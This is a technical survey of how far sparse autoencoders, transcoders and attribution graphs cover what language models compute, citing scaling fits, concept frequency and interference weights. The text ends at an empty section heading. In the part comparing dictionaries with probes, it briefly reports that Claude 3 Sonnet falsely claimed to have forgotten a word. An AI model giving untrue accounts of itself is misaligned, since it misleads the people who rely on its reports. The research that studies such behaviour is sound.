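A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes an activation vector $x$ from one place in the model, computes a strength $f_i$ for each latent, and rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum of learned directions $d_i$, each of length one:

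$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + c_i), \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so a latent is either off or positive. Training adjusts all the weights to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[ \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x) \right]$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The other term penalises the total strength of the latents, which keeps most of them at zero on any one token. Without this penalty, there would be countless ways to rebuild $x$ exactly, nearly all of them meaningless, because a dictionary has more latents than $x$ has dimensions.

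The penalty also makes active latents too weak. Suppose that one direction, at right angles to all the others in use, would ideally have strength $c$. The SAE picks the strength $a$ that minimises $(c-a)^2 + \lambda a$, which is $a = c - \lambda/2$, and the latent disappears if $c$ is below $\lambda/2$. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, call this shrinkage and think it does significant harm. Gao and colleagues avoid it by dropping the penalty and keeping only the $k$ strongest latents on each token.

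In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) applied the method to a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. They recorded the neurons' activations at 8 billion positions in The Pile and trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 latents. The method is broad because its loss doesn't refer to any task. Circuit analysis starts from a chosen behaviour, whereas an SAE produces latents for whatever is in the sample, and somebody has to work out afterwards what each one represents.

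The reconstruction loss is an average over tokens, so a property that rarely occurs contributes little to it. It also measures distance in the activations and ignores the model's predictions, so a large but inconsequential part of $x$ counts for more than a small part that decides the next token. Nor does a low reconstruction error guarantee that the dictionary has found anything interesting. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary could reconstruct every activation perfectly with a single active latent, by having a separate latent for every possible activation.

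### How much of a layer the dictionaries reproduce

Researchers usually report the reconstruction error as variance explained:

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \bar{x}\|^2}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation. A dictionary that always outputs the average scores zero. They also count dead latents, which are never active in a large sample of text and so contribute nothing. Bricken and colleagues used a sample of 100 million examples for this, while Templeton and colleagues and Gao and colleagues used 10 million tokens.

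| Model | Latents | Dead | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer transformer | 4,096 | 4% | 79% of loss recovered |
| One-layer transformer | 131,072 | not given | 94.5% of loss recovered |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1 million | 2% | at least 65% of variance explained |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 4 million | 35% | at least 65% of variance explained |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 34 million | 65% | at least 65% of variance explained |
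| GPT-4 | 16 million | 7% | 10% of pretraining compute recovered |

The results for the one-layer model use zero ablation of its neurons as the baseline. Bricken and colleagues advise taking the 79% "with a significant grain of salt", mainly because they expect a long tail of features, so each further gain would need more latents than the last. They also doubt that all the latents are interpretable. However, one of the researchers, rating blind, scored latents far above neurons. On the team's scale, where anything over 8 counted as quite interpretable, the median neuron scored 0 and the median range of a latent's activation scored 12.

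The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet cover the residual stream halfway through the model, with fewer than 300 latents active on an average token. About two thirds of the latents in the largest dictionary are dead, so only about 12 million are live. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents could die without preventive measures. They reduced this to 7% by initialising the encoder as a copy of the decoder and also training dead latents to model the remaining error.

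OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT-4* estimates that mapping all the concepts in a frontier model may take billions or trillions of features. Passing GPT-4's activations through a dictionary at just one point, five sixths of the way through the layers, lowers its performance to that of a model trained with 10% of the pretraining compute. Even this figure may overstate how much the dictionary captures, because Gao and colleagues used passages of only 64 tokens, and later work on Gemma models found that sparse autoencoders reconstruct early tokens more easily than later ones.

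Simply making dictionaries bigger helps less and less. For dictionaries trained on GPT-4 until they stop improving, Gao and colleagues fit the unexplained share of variance to a formula in the number of latents $n$ and the number active per token $k$:

$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50 + 0.26 \ln k - 0.017 \ln n - 0.042 \ln k \ln n} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085 \ln k}$$

Only the left-hand term depends on $n$, so the other one is what would remain with unlimited latents. Putting in some values gives:

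| Latents | Unexplained, 32 active | Unexplained, 128 active |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 36% | 28% |
| 16 million | 30% | 23% |
| 1 billion | 25% | 20% |
| Unlimited | 20% | 18% |

The bottom two rows extrapolate far beyond any dictionary the researchers trained, so I wouldn't rely on the exact figures. But the fit was substantially better with a constant term. Gao and colleagues were initially unsure why there should be one, and suggested that activations may contain noise or some other structure that a sparse sum can't express.

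### What is in the remainder

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) looked directly at the error vector, $x - \hat{x}$. They used published dictionaries for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, and about 247,000 activations on text from The Pile.

They first tested whether the error can be predicted from the activation. They fitted a matrix $B$ on 150,000 activations so that $Bx$ came as close as possible to the error vector, then tested it on the rest. If the errors had no pattern, this shouldn't work. $Bx$ accounted for between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the dictionary, which suggests that the dictionaries mostly fail to learn large groups of directions. Shrinkage alone doesn't explain this result. Reconstructions by the Gemma dictionaries are about 10% too short, but if that were the only cause, the predicted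 error would point in the same direction as $x$, and the cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.5.

The size of the error is even easier to predict, since a linear function of the activation accounted for 70–95% of the variance in size. Larger dictionaries do badly on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones.

The remainder can therefore be divided into linear error, which $Bx$ predicts, and nonlinear error, which is everything else. In the middle layers of the Gemma models, with the number of active latents held fixed, the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew. As an invented example, a small dictionary might leave 25% of the variance unexplained and a much larger one 18%, with 12 points nonlinear in both cases. All of the improvement would then come from the linear error, which falls from 13 points to 6.

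Engels and colleagues infer that features the dictionary hasn't learned yet sit in the linear error, since only that part shrinks. Some linear error also seems likely to remain however large the dictionary gets. Three further experiments support treating the two parts as different things:

- The size of the nonlinear error is harder to predict from the activation, which is what one would expect if it isn't a sum of ordinary features.
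- A new SAE trained on the nonlinear error left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for one trained on the linear error, and its latents were about 5 percentage points less interpretable.
- Adding either part back to the reconstruction reduced the model's loss roughly in proportion to that part's size.

The gaps in the middle experiment are small, and it used a single dictionary. The loss result matters more for coverage because it shows that the nonlinear remainder isn't just noise that the model ignores.

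A better search for the right latents, using the same dictionary directions, cut the total unexplained variance by 3–5% but barely reduced the nonlinear error, so a weak encoder isn't the main cause of that error. Reconstructions of the preceding attention layer, MLP block and residual stream predicted 4–14% of the nonlinear error.

In two middle layers, the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as dictionary size increased. In the other layers that Engels and colleagues checked, it fell somewhat, although there were few dictionaries to compare. The error also falls when more latents may be active at once, but this makes each token's explanation longer and gives researchers more to understand.

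### Which concepts get a latent of their own

We can't tell from variance explained whether a particular concept is in the dictionary. Templeton and colleagues tested for particular concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet. They gave the model a short phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", took the five latents most active on the last token, and had Sonnet describe each latent from the texts that activate it. A human rater then judged whether any of the descriptions was specific to the concept.

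Sonnet can list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs in the 34-million-latent dictionary.

Whether a concept has a latent depends largely on how often it appears in text. Templeton and colleagues took 100–200 concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruit and vegetables) and counted how often each name occurred in text similar to the SAE's training data. Elements mentioned often nearly always had a latent, and those mentioned rarely usually didn't. Larger dictionaries had latents for rarer concepts. The frequency above which a concept was more likely than not to have a latent was similar across the categories.

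This frequency was always slightly below one divided by the number of latents that aren't dead. When the researchers multiplied each concept's frequency by that number, the curves for all three dictionaries roughly coincided. They give no equation, but the relation has the form

$$P(\text{concept has a latent}) \approx S\big(\ln (f \cdot N_{\text{alive}})\big)$$

where $f$ is the concept's frequency per token and $S$ is an S-shaped curve that passes 50% when $f \cdot N_{\text{alive}}$ is a little under 1.

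| Dictionary | Latents not dead | Frequency for an even chance, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1.0 million | once in 1 million tokens |
| 4 million | 2.7 million | once in 3 million tokens |
| 34 million | 12 million | once in 12 million tokens |

The method probably misses some latents, because it counts a latent as absent if Sonnet describes it badly or if it ranks sixth or lower on the chosen phrase. The frequencies are also rough, since a search for "lead" finds the verb as well as the metal. These errors would move individual points on the curve, but they seem unlikely to make three dictionaries of very different sizes line up.

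A dictionary can also represent a concept that has no latent of its own by combining more general latents. Templeton and colleagues note that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. The reconstruction may represent the boroughs that lack latents in the same way. The 60% is therefore a share of concepts and doesn't measure how much of Sonnet's knowledge of London the dictionary loses.

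Conversely, a latent can cover only part of a concept. In the one-layer model, Bricken and colleagues found a latent for Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activate the latent, rising to 98% where the latent is most active. But in several examples the latent was inactive on the Arabic prefix "al-", and a different Arabic latent was active instead.

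Larger dictionaries divide concepts more finely. Sonnet's smallest dictionary has one latent for San Francisco, the next has two and the largest has eleven. One dictionary for the one-layer model has over a hundred latents that respond mainly to the word "the" in different contexts. Much of any added capacity therefore goes to finer distinctions among common things, but new concepts also appear. The two larger Sonnet dictionaries have a group of earthquake latents with no counterpart in the smallest.

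### A concept seen once in a billion tokens

By this relation, a dictionary needs about a billion working latents to have an even chance of including one for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. The largest Sonnet dictionary has 12 million, more than 80 times too few, which makes $f \cdot N_{\text{alive}}$ 0.012. The SAE would need nearly 3 billion latents in total if 65% of them died, as in that dictionary, or about 1.1 billion if 7% died. Each latent has an encoder vector and a decoder vector as long as the activation. For a model with a residual stream of 4,096 numbers (an invented figure, since Anthropic doesn't publish Sonnet's), 1.1 billion latents would take about 9 trillion weights for a single layer.

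A concept also has to appear often enough in the training text for the SAE to learn it. Gao and colleagues trained their largest dictionary on 40 billion tokens, which would contain a one-in-a-billion-token concept about 40 times. If learning a latent took 1,000 examples, the training text would have to be a trillion tokens long. Templeton and colleagues think they have probably found orders of magnitude fewer features than Sonnet contains, and that finding the rest, in every layer, with current methods would take more compute than training the model did.

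Even if a dictionary had the latent, the usual checks might not reveal it. A latent that is active once in a billion tokens has a 99% chance of never being active in a sample of 10 million, so it would count as dead under the standard test. It would probably respond to related text too, which would make it more likely to be active in the sample.

A coverage score would also barely change if the dictionary missed the concept. If losing it raises the model's loss by 5 nats each time it comes up, and it comes up once in a billion tokens, the average loss rises by 0.000000005 nats.

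Together, though, rare concepts can make up a substantial share of all concept occurrences. Templeton and colleagues speculate that their relation is connected to Zipf's law, by which the $n$th most common item occurs about $1/n$ times as often as the most common one. If a model had a billion concepts that followed this law exactly, a dictionary of the 12 million most common would contain 1.2% of the concepts but account for 79% of their occurrences. The missing concepts would account for the other 21%. How complete the dictionary seems therefore depends on whether a researcher counts concepts or occurrences.

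### What the training text changes

An SAE can only learn from the text it is trained on, which may differ from the model's own training data and from the text the model handles in use. For example, Anthropic had already fine-tuned Sonnet as a chat assistant, but Templeton and colleagues trained its SAEs on text similar to parts of the pretraining data, with no conversations in the format Sonnet uses.

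The dictionaries still worked on chats to some extent. Several latents are active on a wide range of chat-format prompts. One of them, which responds to dialogue and to assistants in ordinary text, seems to help represent Sonnet's own role. When the researchers set this latent to a strongly negative value and asked Sonnet who it was, it described itself as a person. Latents trained only on text also respond to images of the things they represent, such as the Golden Gate Bridge.

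These examples show that latents can transfer, but not how much is missing. If fine-tuning gave Sonnet a feature that hardly ever appears in pretraining text, an SAE trained on that text would probably not have learned it, and inspecting the SAE's latents wouldn't reveal the gap. Templeton and colleagues list the lack of chat data as a limitation and say they would like to include some in future. A milder version of the problem arises between two collections of ordinary text. The Gemma dictionary, for example, had far more inactive latents on text less like its training data.

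The frequency relation suggests that an SAE could capture rare concepts with fewer latents if it were trained on a specialised collection of text. A drug name that occurs once in a billion tokens of web text might occur once in a million tokens of medical papers, so about a million working latents should be enough instead of a billion. This assumes that what matters is how common a concept is in the SAE's training text, rather than in the model's. Templeton and colleagues couldn't tell which matters, because the Sonnet SAEs were trained on text that closely resembled the model's own training text. If the drug was too rare in the model's training text for the model to form a feature for it, changing the SAE's training text won't help.

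A dictionary may also describe the text more than the model. Bricken and colleagues checked this by shuffling the entries of each weight matrix in their one-layer transformer and training an SAE on the result. Many of the SAE's latents still responded to single tokens, such as "file" or "nature". These latents must come from the data, because the shuffled model had learned nothing. They couldn't make much sense of the other latents. The richer latents in the real model, like the one for Arabic script, therefore seem to reflect something the model learned. But a latent that responds to one token is weak evidence about the model, even though it is easy to describe.

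### Dictionaries trained with different random seeds

Two SAEs that differ only in their random initial weights can learn different latents. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) measures how many latents have a counterpart in another run. The overlap falls as dictionaries grow and as more latents are active at once, and rises with longer training. It is much lower for SAEs trained on Llama 8B than for those trained on the smaller models tested. Earlier work on GPT-2 found that over 90% of latents reappeared, but it used smaller dictionaries and an older kind of SAE that penalises the total activation of its latents. The 2025 paper also finds that this older kind is more consistent between runs.

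If training a sparse dictionary a second time produces a different list of features, at least one of the lists doesn't exactly match the model's features. This makes it hard to count how many of the model's features have been explained.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compares up to 96 SAEs that differ only in their random seed. It finds that unstable latents rarely reappear individually, but the low-dimensional spaces they span do. For example, a model might represent the time of day as a position on a circle, which lies in a plane. One SAE might have latents for midnight, 4 a.m., 8 a.m. and so on, and another might have latents for 2 a.m., 6 a.m., 10 a.m. and so on. The two SAEs would have no matching latents, even though both sets span the same plane.

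If most unstable latents are like this, dictionaries from different runs capture the same information but divide it into latents differently. Variance explained would then be similar for every seed, while a count of explained latents would partly reflect arbitrary divisions. Some latents are more stable. Bricken and colleagues trained a second one-layer transformer from a different seed, and its dictionary had a close match for the Arabic latent; the two latents' activations had a correlation of 0.91. They had picked the Arabic latent because it was easy to analyse, so it is probably not typical.

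### Tests against other methods

None of these measurements can show what share of a model's true features a dictionary has found, because nobody has a list of them. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, avoided this problem by testing SAEs on synthetic data made from known features. The SAEs recovered only 9% of those features. How far this result carries over to a language model depends on how closely the synthetic data resembles real activations, which is hard to judge without knowing the real features. Still, the SAEs missed most of the features in data built to suit the theory behind them, which is a reason not to assume that they find most of the features in a language model.

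Other tests measure how useful dictionaries are for a task. Gao and colleagues took 61 yes-or-no properties of text, such as sentiment or language, and looked for the single latent that best predicted each one. Latents did much better than single coordinates of the residual stream, and larger dictionaries generally did better than smaller ones. But a single coordinate is a weak baseline. The obvious comparison is with a linear probe, a classifier that uses labelled examples to find the direction in the whole activation that best predicts a property.

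In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested classifiers built on SAE latents in conditions that are difficult for ordinary probes, where a good set of concepts should help. Their post *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that these classifiers did not consistently beat the baselines. The latents did better on some individual datasets, but according to the paper, adding them to a set of other methods gave no consistent improvement. SAEs had also looked promising for spotting spurious correlations and poor-quality datasets, but simpler methods achieved similar results. The researchers don't rule out that SAEs are useful for other tasks. They warn that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to usefulness.

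Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found a similar result when they tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompts that were not in the classifier's training data. SAEs did worse than linear probes, which also need much less compute. Partly because of this, the team lowered the priority of fundamental SAE research for the time being.

One commenter replied that these results really test whether a classifier generalises better if it depends on only a few sensible concepts. In the commenter's view, that hypothesis isn't specifically about SAEs, and there was never a strong reason to expect interpretability to help with generalisation. The commenter still thought the experiments were valuable as evidence about interpretability in general.

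This seems to explain why SAEs didn't outperform linear probes, but it doesn't fully explain why they did worse. A linear probe reads the same activations that the SAE compresses, so if a classifier does worse on the latents, either the reconstruction has dropped relevant information or the dictionary has spread it over so many latents that the classifier struggles to recombine it. In either case, the dictionary would fail to cover that concept, and the results don't show which one occurred.

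But probes need labelled examples, and somebody has to know what to look for. In a few case studies with only a handful of examples, Templeton and colleagues built probe directions from the same prompts they had used to find latents. They couldn't interpret any of the probe directions from the texts that activated them, and in most cases couldn't steer the model with them, even where steering with the latent worked. They also found a latent for internal conflict that they hadn't anticipated. It was active just before Sonnet falsely claimed to have forgotten a word they had asked it to forget, and strengthening it made the model say that it couldn't forget the word.

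## From circuits on single prompts to connections that hold on every input

A dictionary lists features but not the computation that connects them. To explain how a model gets from "Dallas" to "Austin", researchers have to trace which features activate which others through several layers of neurons. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explain why this is hard with SAEs in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. An SAE feature typically combines many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so a circuit that runs through them can become too large to work with. Transcoders avoid this by replacing the neurons, so the direct effect of one feature on another is a virtual weight.

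### A replacement model

At Anthropic, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained what they call a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to reconstruct the MLP output at that layer and every later one. The reconstruction for layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W^{k \to \ell} a^{k}$$

where $a^k$ holds the strengths of the features that read at layer $k$, and $W^{k \to \ell}$ holds the directions they write to layer $\ell$. Their largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, of which 88 were active on an average token. The largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, had 30 million features, with 235 active.

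Replacing every MLP block with the transcoder, while running the attention heads as usual, gives a replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's in 50% of cases. The test used only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the 50% doesn't measure agreement on ordinary text. The test excluded tokens the original got wrong and easy tokens, where the two models would presumably agree more often.

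A replacement that gives a different answer half the time is a poor guide to any particular prompt. Ameisen and colleagues therefore adapt it to the prompt they want to study:

1. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention weights and the scaling factors in its normalisation steps.
2. They fix both at the recorded values in the replacement.
3. At every layer and position, they add an error term equal to whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct.

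The adapted model's output is exactly the same as the original's, but this isn't evidence of coverage. The outputs would match even if the transcoder had learned nothing, because the error terms would supply everything.

### Attribution graphs

Once the attention weights and scaling factors are fixed, the effects of earlier features on a later one simply add up. Ameisen and colleagues draw them as an attribution graph, whose nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the likely next tokens. The strength of the connection from a feature $s$ to a feature $t$ is

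$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the strength of $s$ on this prompt and $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all the direct routes between the two, through the stream and through attention heads.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. On the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to favour "Austin". A more direct route also connects Dallas to Austin. To test the two-step route, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated California features found on a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento".

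Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the researchers keep only the nodes and connections with the most influence on the output. They measure what is left with a completeness score, the share of the input to important nodes that comes from nodes still in the graph and not from error terms or deleted nodes. For a prompt in which the model completes the acronym of the "International Advanced Security Group", the score depends on the size of the graph as follows:

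| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (default setting) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

A stricter score counts only the influence on the output that can be traced all the way back to the prompt's tokens. On "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone", the full graph has a completeness of 0.80 but a stricter score of only 0.61. The stricter score is lower because the fractions accounted for at each step multiply along a path. If each step accounts for 80% of its input, two steps together account for only 64%.

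### How often the graphs give an explanation

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This share of inputs is rough, because the researchers chose the prompts and judged the results themselves. They also stress that their published examples are successes, and that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

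Many of the failures happen because the graph treats the attention weights as fixed. For example, Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the prediction but doesn't show why a head attended to it, which is the essential part of induction. Graphs for multiple-choice questions also leave out how the model found the right option.

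In other cases the transcoder has missed too much. When a request for malware was written in scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. The graphs also leave out inactive features, which can matter. Haiku has features that represent being unable to answer a question. These are active by default, and a familiar name suppresses them. To explain why the model then answers, a researcher has to know to look for the suppressed features, which aren't in the graph.

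The connections that do appear are fairly reliable over short distances. Across 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the effect on the second of ablating the first. They also disturbed the original model and its adapted replacement in the same way. One layer later, the two had changed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over the following layers.

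### Why each graph describes only one prompt

The transcoder was trained on a broad sample of text, and its weights are the same on every input. But each graph is specific to one prompt, because its attention weights, scaling factors, error terms and active features depend on that prompt. If a head gives "Dallas" an attention weight of 0.6 in one sentence and 0 in another, any route from "Dallas" through that head has 60% of its full strength in the first graph and is missing from the second.

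Combining many graphs into a general account is difficult because different features may do the same job on different prompts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features also became more specific as the transcoder grew. The researchers group related features by hand, which takes a lot of work and makes it hard to compare mechanisms across prompts.

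### Grouping training text automatically

Another approach is to let the model's own behaviour determine which predictions belong together, and then explain each group. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suggest that language models learn a large number of separate skills, which they call quanta. They looked for these in the smallest Pythia model:

1. They took 10,000 tokens on which the model's loss was below 0.1 nats, which means that it gave the right token a probability of over 90%.
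2. For each token, they computed the gradient, a list of how the loss on that token would respond to a small change in each of the model's weights.
3. They compared the directions of the gradients. Two predictions that depend on the same weights in the same way should have similar gradients.
4. They sorted the tokens into 400 clusters by this similarity.

Many, but not all, of the clusters make sense. One consists of numbers that continue a sequence. In most clusters the model predicts the same token throughout, and usually for a shared reason.

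The clusters contain 25 tokens on average, all of which the model predicts almost perfectly. Such tokens are common in ordinary text but contribute little to the model's average loss. The clusters leave out every prediction on which the model narrows down the possibilities without being sure of the answer, so we can't infer from them what share of the training text a set of 400 skills would cover. The method also assumes that each prediction depends on one skill. Michaud and colleagues think this is probably unrealistic, because the loss on most tokens improves at several model sizes, which suggests that several skills contribute.

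Their theory does allow a rough calculation of how much a list of skills might cover. It assumes that the $k$th most common skill is used with a frequency proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$. The rate at which the loss of Pythia models falls with size implies an $\alpha$ of 0.083, while the sizes of the clusters imply about 0.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. If the theory is right, the most common skills would account for these shares of all uses:

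| Skills explained | $\alpha = 0.083$ | $\alpha = 0.24$ |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 42% | 79% |
| 1 million | 70% | 97% |

Both values of $\alpha$ are consistent with the data, but they lead to very different conclusions. At the lower value, explaining a million skills would still leave almost a third of what the model does unexplained.

The clusters are only lists of examples and don't explain how the model makes its predictions. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, go further by finding circuits made of interpretable features. Their pipeline finds behaviours automatically, then finds a circuit for each. It has produced thousands of circuits, probably including some for behaviours that no researcher would have thought to study. They also used feature circuits to make a classifier generalise better, by ablating the features that a person judged irrelevant to its task.

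This removes the bias in which tasks researchers pick, but the number of circuits, even in the thousands, doesn't measure the share of the training text they cover. The circuits could cover most of what a model does or very little of it, depending on how common the behaviours are and how much of each one its circuit explains.

### Virtual weights and interference

Ameisen and colleagues would ultimately like to have interpretable units with connections that are valid on every input. Virtual weights are the obvious candidates, because they don't depend on the text. For two transcoder features, the virtual weight is

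$$V_{st} = \Big( \sum_{\ell} d_s^{\ell} \Big) \cdot e_t$$

where $d_s^{\ell}$ is what feature $s$ writes at layer $\ell$, $e_t$ is the direction that feature $t$ reads, and the sum runs over the layers between them.

But every feature shares the same stream, so nearly every pair has some virtual weight, even pairs of unrelated features. Suppose 4,096 features write random directions of length one into a stream of 256 numbers, and 4,096 others read random directions from it. A typical virtual weight would be about 0.06, but the largest of the 17 million would be around 0.3 by chance. Researchers call these accidental connections interference weights.

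Real models appear to have many strong connections between features that are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues listed the largest virtual weights of a feature for naming a game and found that many of the connected features had no clear relation to games. They then checked which connected pairs among 1,000 features were ever active together in a sample of about 150 million tokens. Even among the largest one in a million positive weights, a significant proportion joined features that were never active together in the sample. A larger sample might show that some of these connections are used.

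One remedy is to restrict the analysis to features active on a single task. When the researchers did this for the addition of two numbers below 100, most of the connections made sense. For example, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 promotes features for sums ending in 5. But this again limits the analysis to a narrow task.

The other remedy is to weight each connection by how often its two features are active together on broad text:

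$$V_{st}^{\text{weighted}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_s a_t]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]} \, V_{st}$$

With this formula, many more of the game feature's strongest connections were interpretable. However, the formula can raise the rank of a tiny virtual weight just because the two features often occur together. It also handles suppression badly, because if one feature always switches another off, the two are never active together and their connection gets a weight of zero.

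### A one-layer model written out in full

In these larger models, researchers could only suspect that a particular weight was interference. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, chose a model small enough to check. They trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters on English text and code, replaced its MLP block with a transcoder of 4,096 features, and wrote out every virtual weight in the result. The model has a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, 1,024 positions and four attention heads, which gives the following numbers of weights:

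| Connection | Virtual weights |
|---|---|
| Token or position to next-token logit | 21 million |
| Token or position to feature | 21 million |
| Feature to next-token logit | 17 million |
| Token or position to next-token logit, through a head | 84 million |
| Token or position to feature, through a head | 84 million |
| Pairs of tokens or positions that determine attention | 105 million |

There are about 331 million weights in total, over 100 times the number of parameters in the original model. With a correction for the transcoder's errors, they reproduce it exactly.

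Turner and colleagues measured two properties of a weight. Its effectiveness is how much it changes the model's predictions, estimated as the KL divergence between the predictions with and without it. For a weight $w$ that leads directly to the logit of token $j$, the estimate is

$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac{1}{2} \, w^2 \; \mathbb{E}\left[ s^2 \, p_j (1 - p_j) \right]$$

where $s$ is the strength of the source and $p_j$ is the probability that the model gives to token $j$. A large weight can therefore have almost no effect if its target is always very unlikely when its source is active. The researchers computed this for all the weights over about 537 million tokens of training text.

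Helpfulness is the average rise in the model's loss when the weight is removed, so it is positive if the weight improves predictions and negative if it makes them worse. Suppose a weight raises a token's logit by 1, bringing its probability to 0.1. Removing the weight raises the loss by 0.93 nats if that token comes next and lowers it by 0.07 if any other token does. The weight is therefore helpful in such contexts only if the token comes next more than about 6.5% of the time.

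Measuring helpfulness takes far more computation because most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others, so their average effect is close to zero. For the weights in general, the researchers used random samples and a billion tokens.

### A weight that never helps

The model can complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", which appears in the titles of some academic papers in its training text. After the token "IN", it correctly predicts "E". But the largest virtual weight from "IN" directly to the logits favours "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training set. Whenever this weight changes the prediction, it makes the prediction worse.

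The weight hardly matters because other parts of the model lower the score of "utions" so much. It is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". When the researchers sorted the weights by effectiveness instead of size, the top ones all favoured plausible upper-case continuations, with "T" first and "E" second.

This example doesn't depend on the transcoder, since both ends of the weight are ordinary tokens. Imperfect dictionaries are therefore not the only cause of interference. The example also shows that an analyst who reads a model's largest weights could describe a connection correctly but wrongly conclude that the model uses it to predict text.

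But a weight's size is sometimes a good guide to whether it helps. The largest weights of a feature for Chinese text, which favour Chinese punctuation and the bytes that begin Chinese characters, are very helpful. Effectiveness doesn't always separate helpful weights from harmful ones either. A feature for word endings in French and other European languages has both kinds among its fairly effective weights. Across the whole model, only the most effective weights are reliably helpful. In each of the six groups, the most effective helpful weight is at least ten times as effective as any harmful one.

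The measurements can also show how a feature works when the raw weights are misleading. One feature is strongly active only on line breaks in blocks of code. Its largest positive inputs come from positions in the text, but other inputs from the same positions roughly cancel them. Its most effective inputs are negative weights from spaces and similar tokens. Attention to nearby code pushes the feature towards activity on both line breaks and spaces, and the negative weights stop it from being strongly active on spaces.

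### How many weights the model needs

If most virtual weights were interference, removing them would leave a small set that people could read. Turner and colleagues removed weights in order, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on text that they had not used for training or scoring:

| Weights removed | Weights left | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
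| 70% | 99 million | 0.01 |
| 85% | 50 million | 0.07 |

Removing 85% of the weights raised the loss only slightly, by an amount the researchers round to 0.1. The model's loss is 3.38, compared with 8.32 for guessing every token with equal probability, so the remaining 15% of the weights preserve over 98% of the model's improvement over guessing. Removing the smallest weights instead did far more damage. But the remaining 50 million weights are still 17 times as many as the original model's parameters. When the researchers kept only 1% of the weights, about as many as the original has parameters, performance suffered badly.

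A better way to rank the weights might not help much. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had a positive average helpfulness, and tens of percent were clearly helpful even after allowing for sampling error. Many of these help only slightly. The researchers estimate that keeping the most helpful 2.4% of the weights (about 8 million) would preserve 90% of the total helpfulness, and keeping 13.6% (about 45 million) would preserve 99%. These estimates add up the effects of single weights, so removing many at once could do more damage than estimated.

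Even on the most favourable of these figures, reading all 8 million weights at one per second without stopping would take three months, and this is for a single-layer model. Reading the weights also wouldn't be enough to understand them, since the four attention heads and some of the transcoder's features are probably polysemantic.

So interference is only part of what prevents a short global description. Removing it would still leave tens of millions of connections that improve the model's predictions. A short description could still exist. The 331 million virtual weights all follow from 2.9 million parameters and the transcoder, so they must have a lot of structure. A rule such as "upper-case fragments tend to follow upper-case fragments" might replace thousands of separate weights between tokens.

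Turner and colleagues similarly suspect that the model looks complicated because they described it in terms of individual tokens and features. They think it might look simpler in terms of languages or parts of speech, for example. Decomposing the weight matrices might also produce such units, though the researchers expect similar interference between the resulting pieces.

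## Explaining the weights themselves

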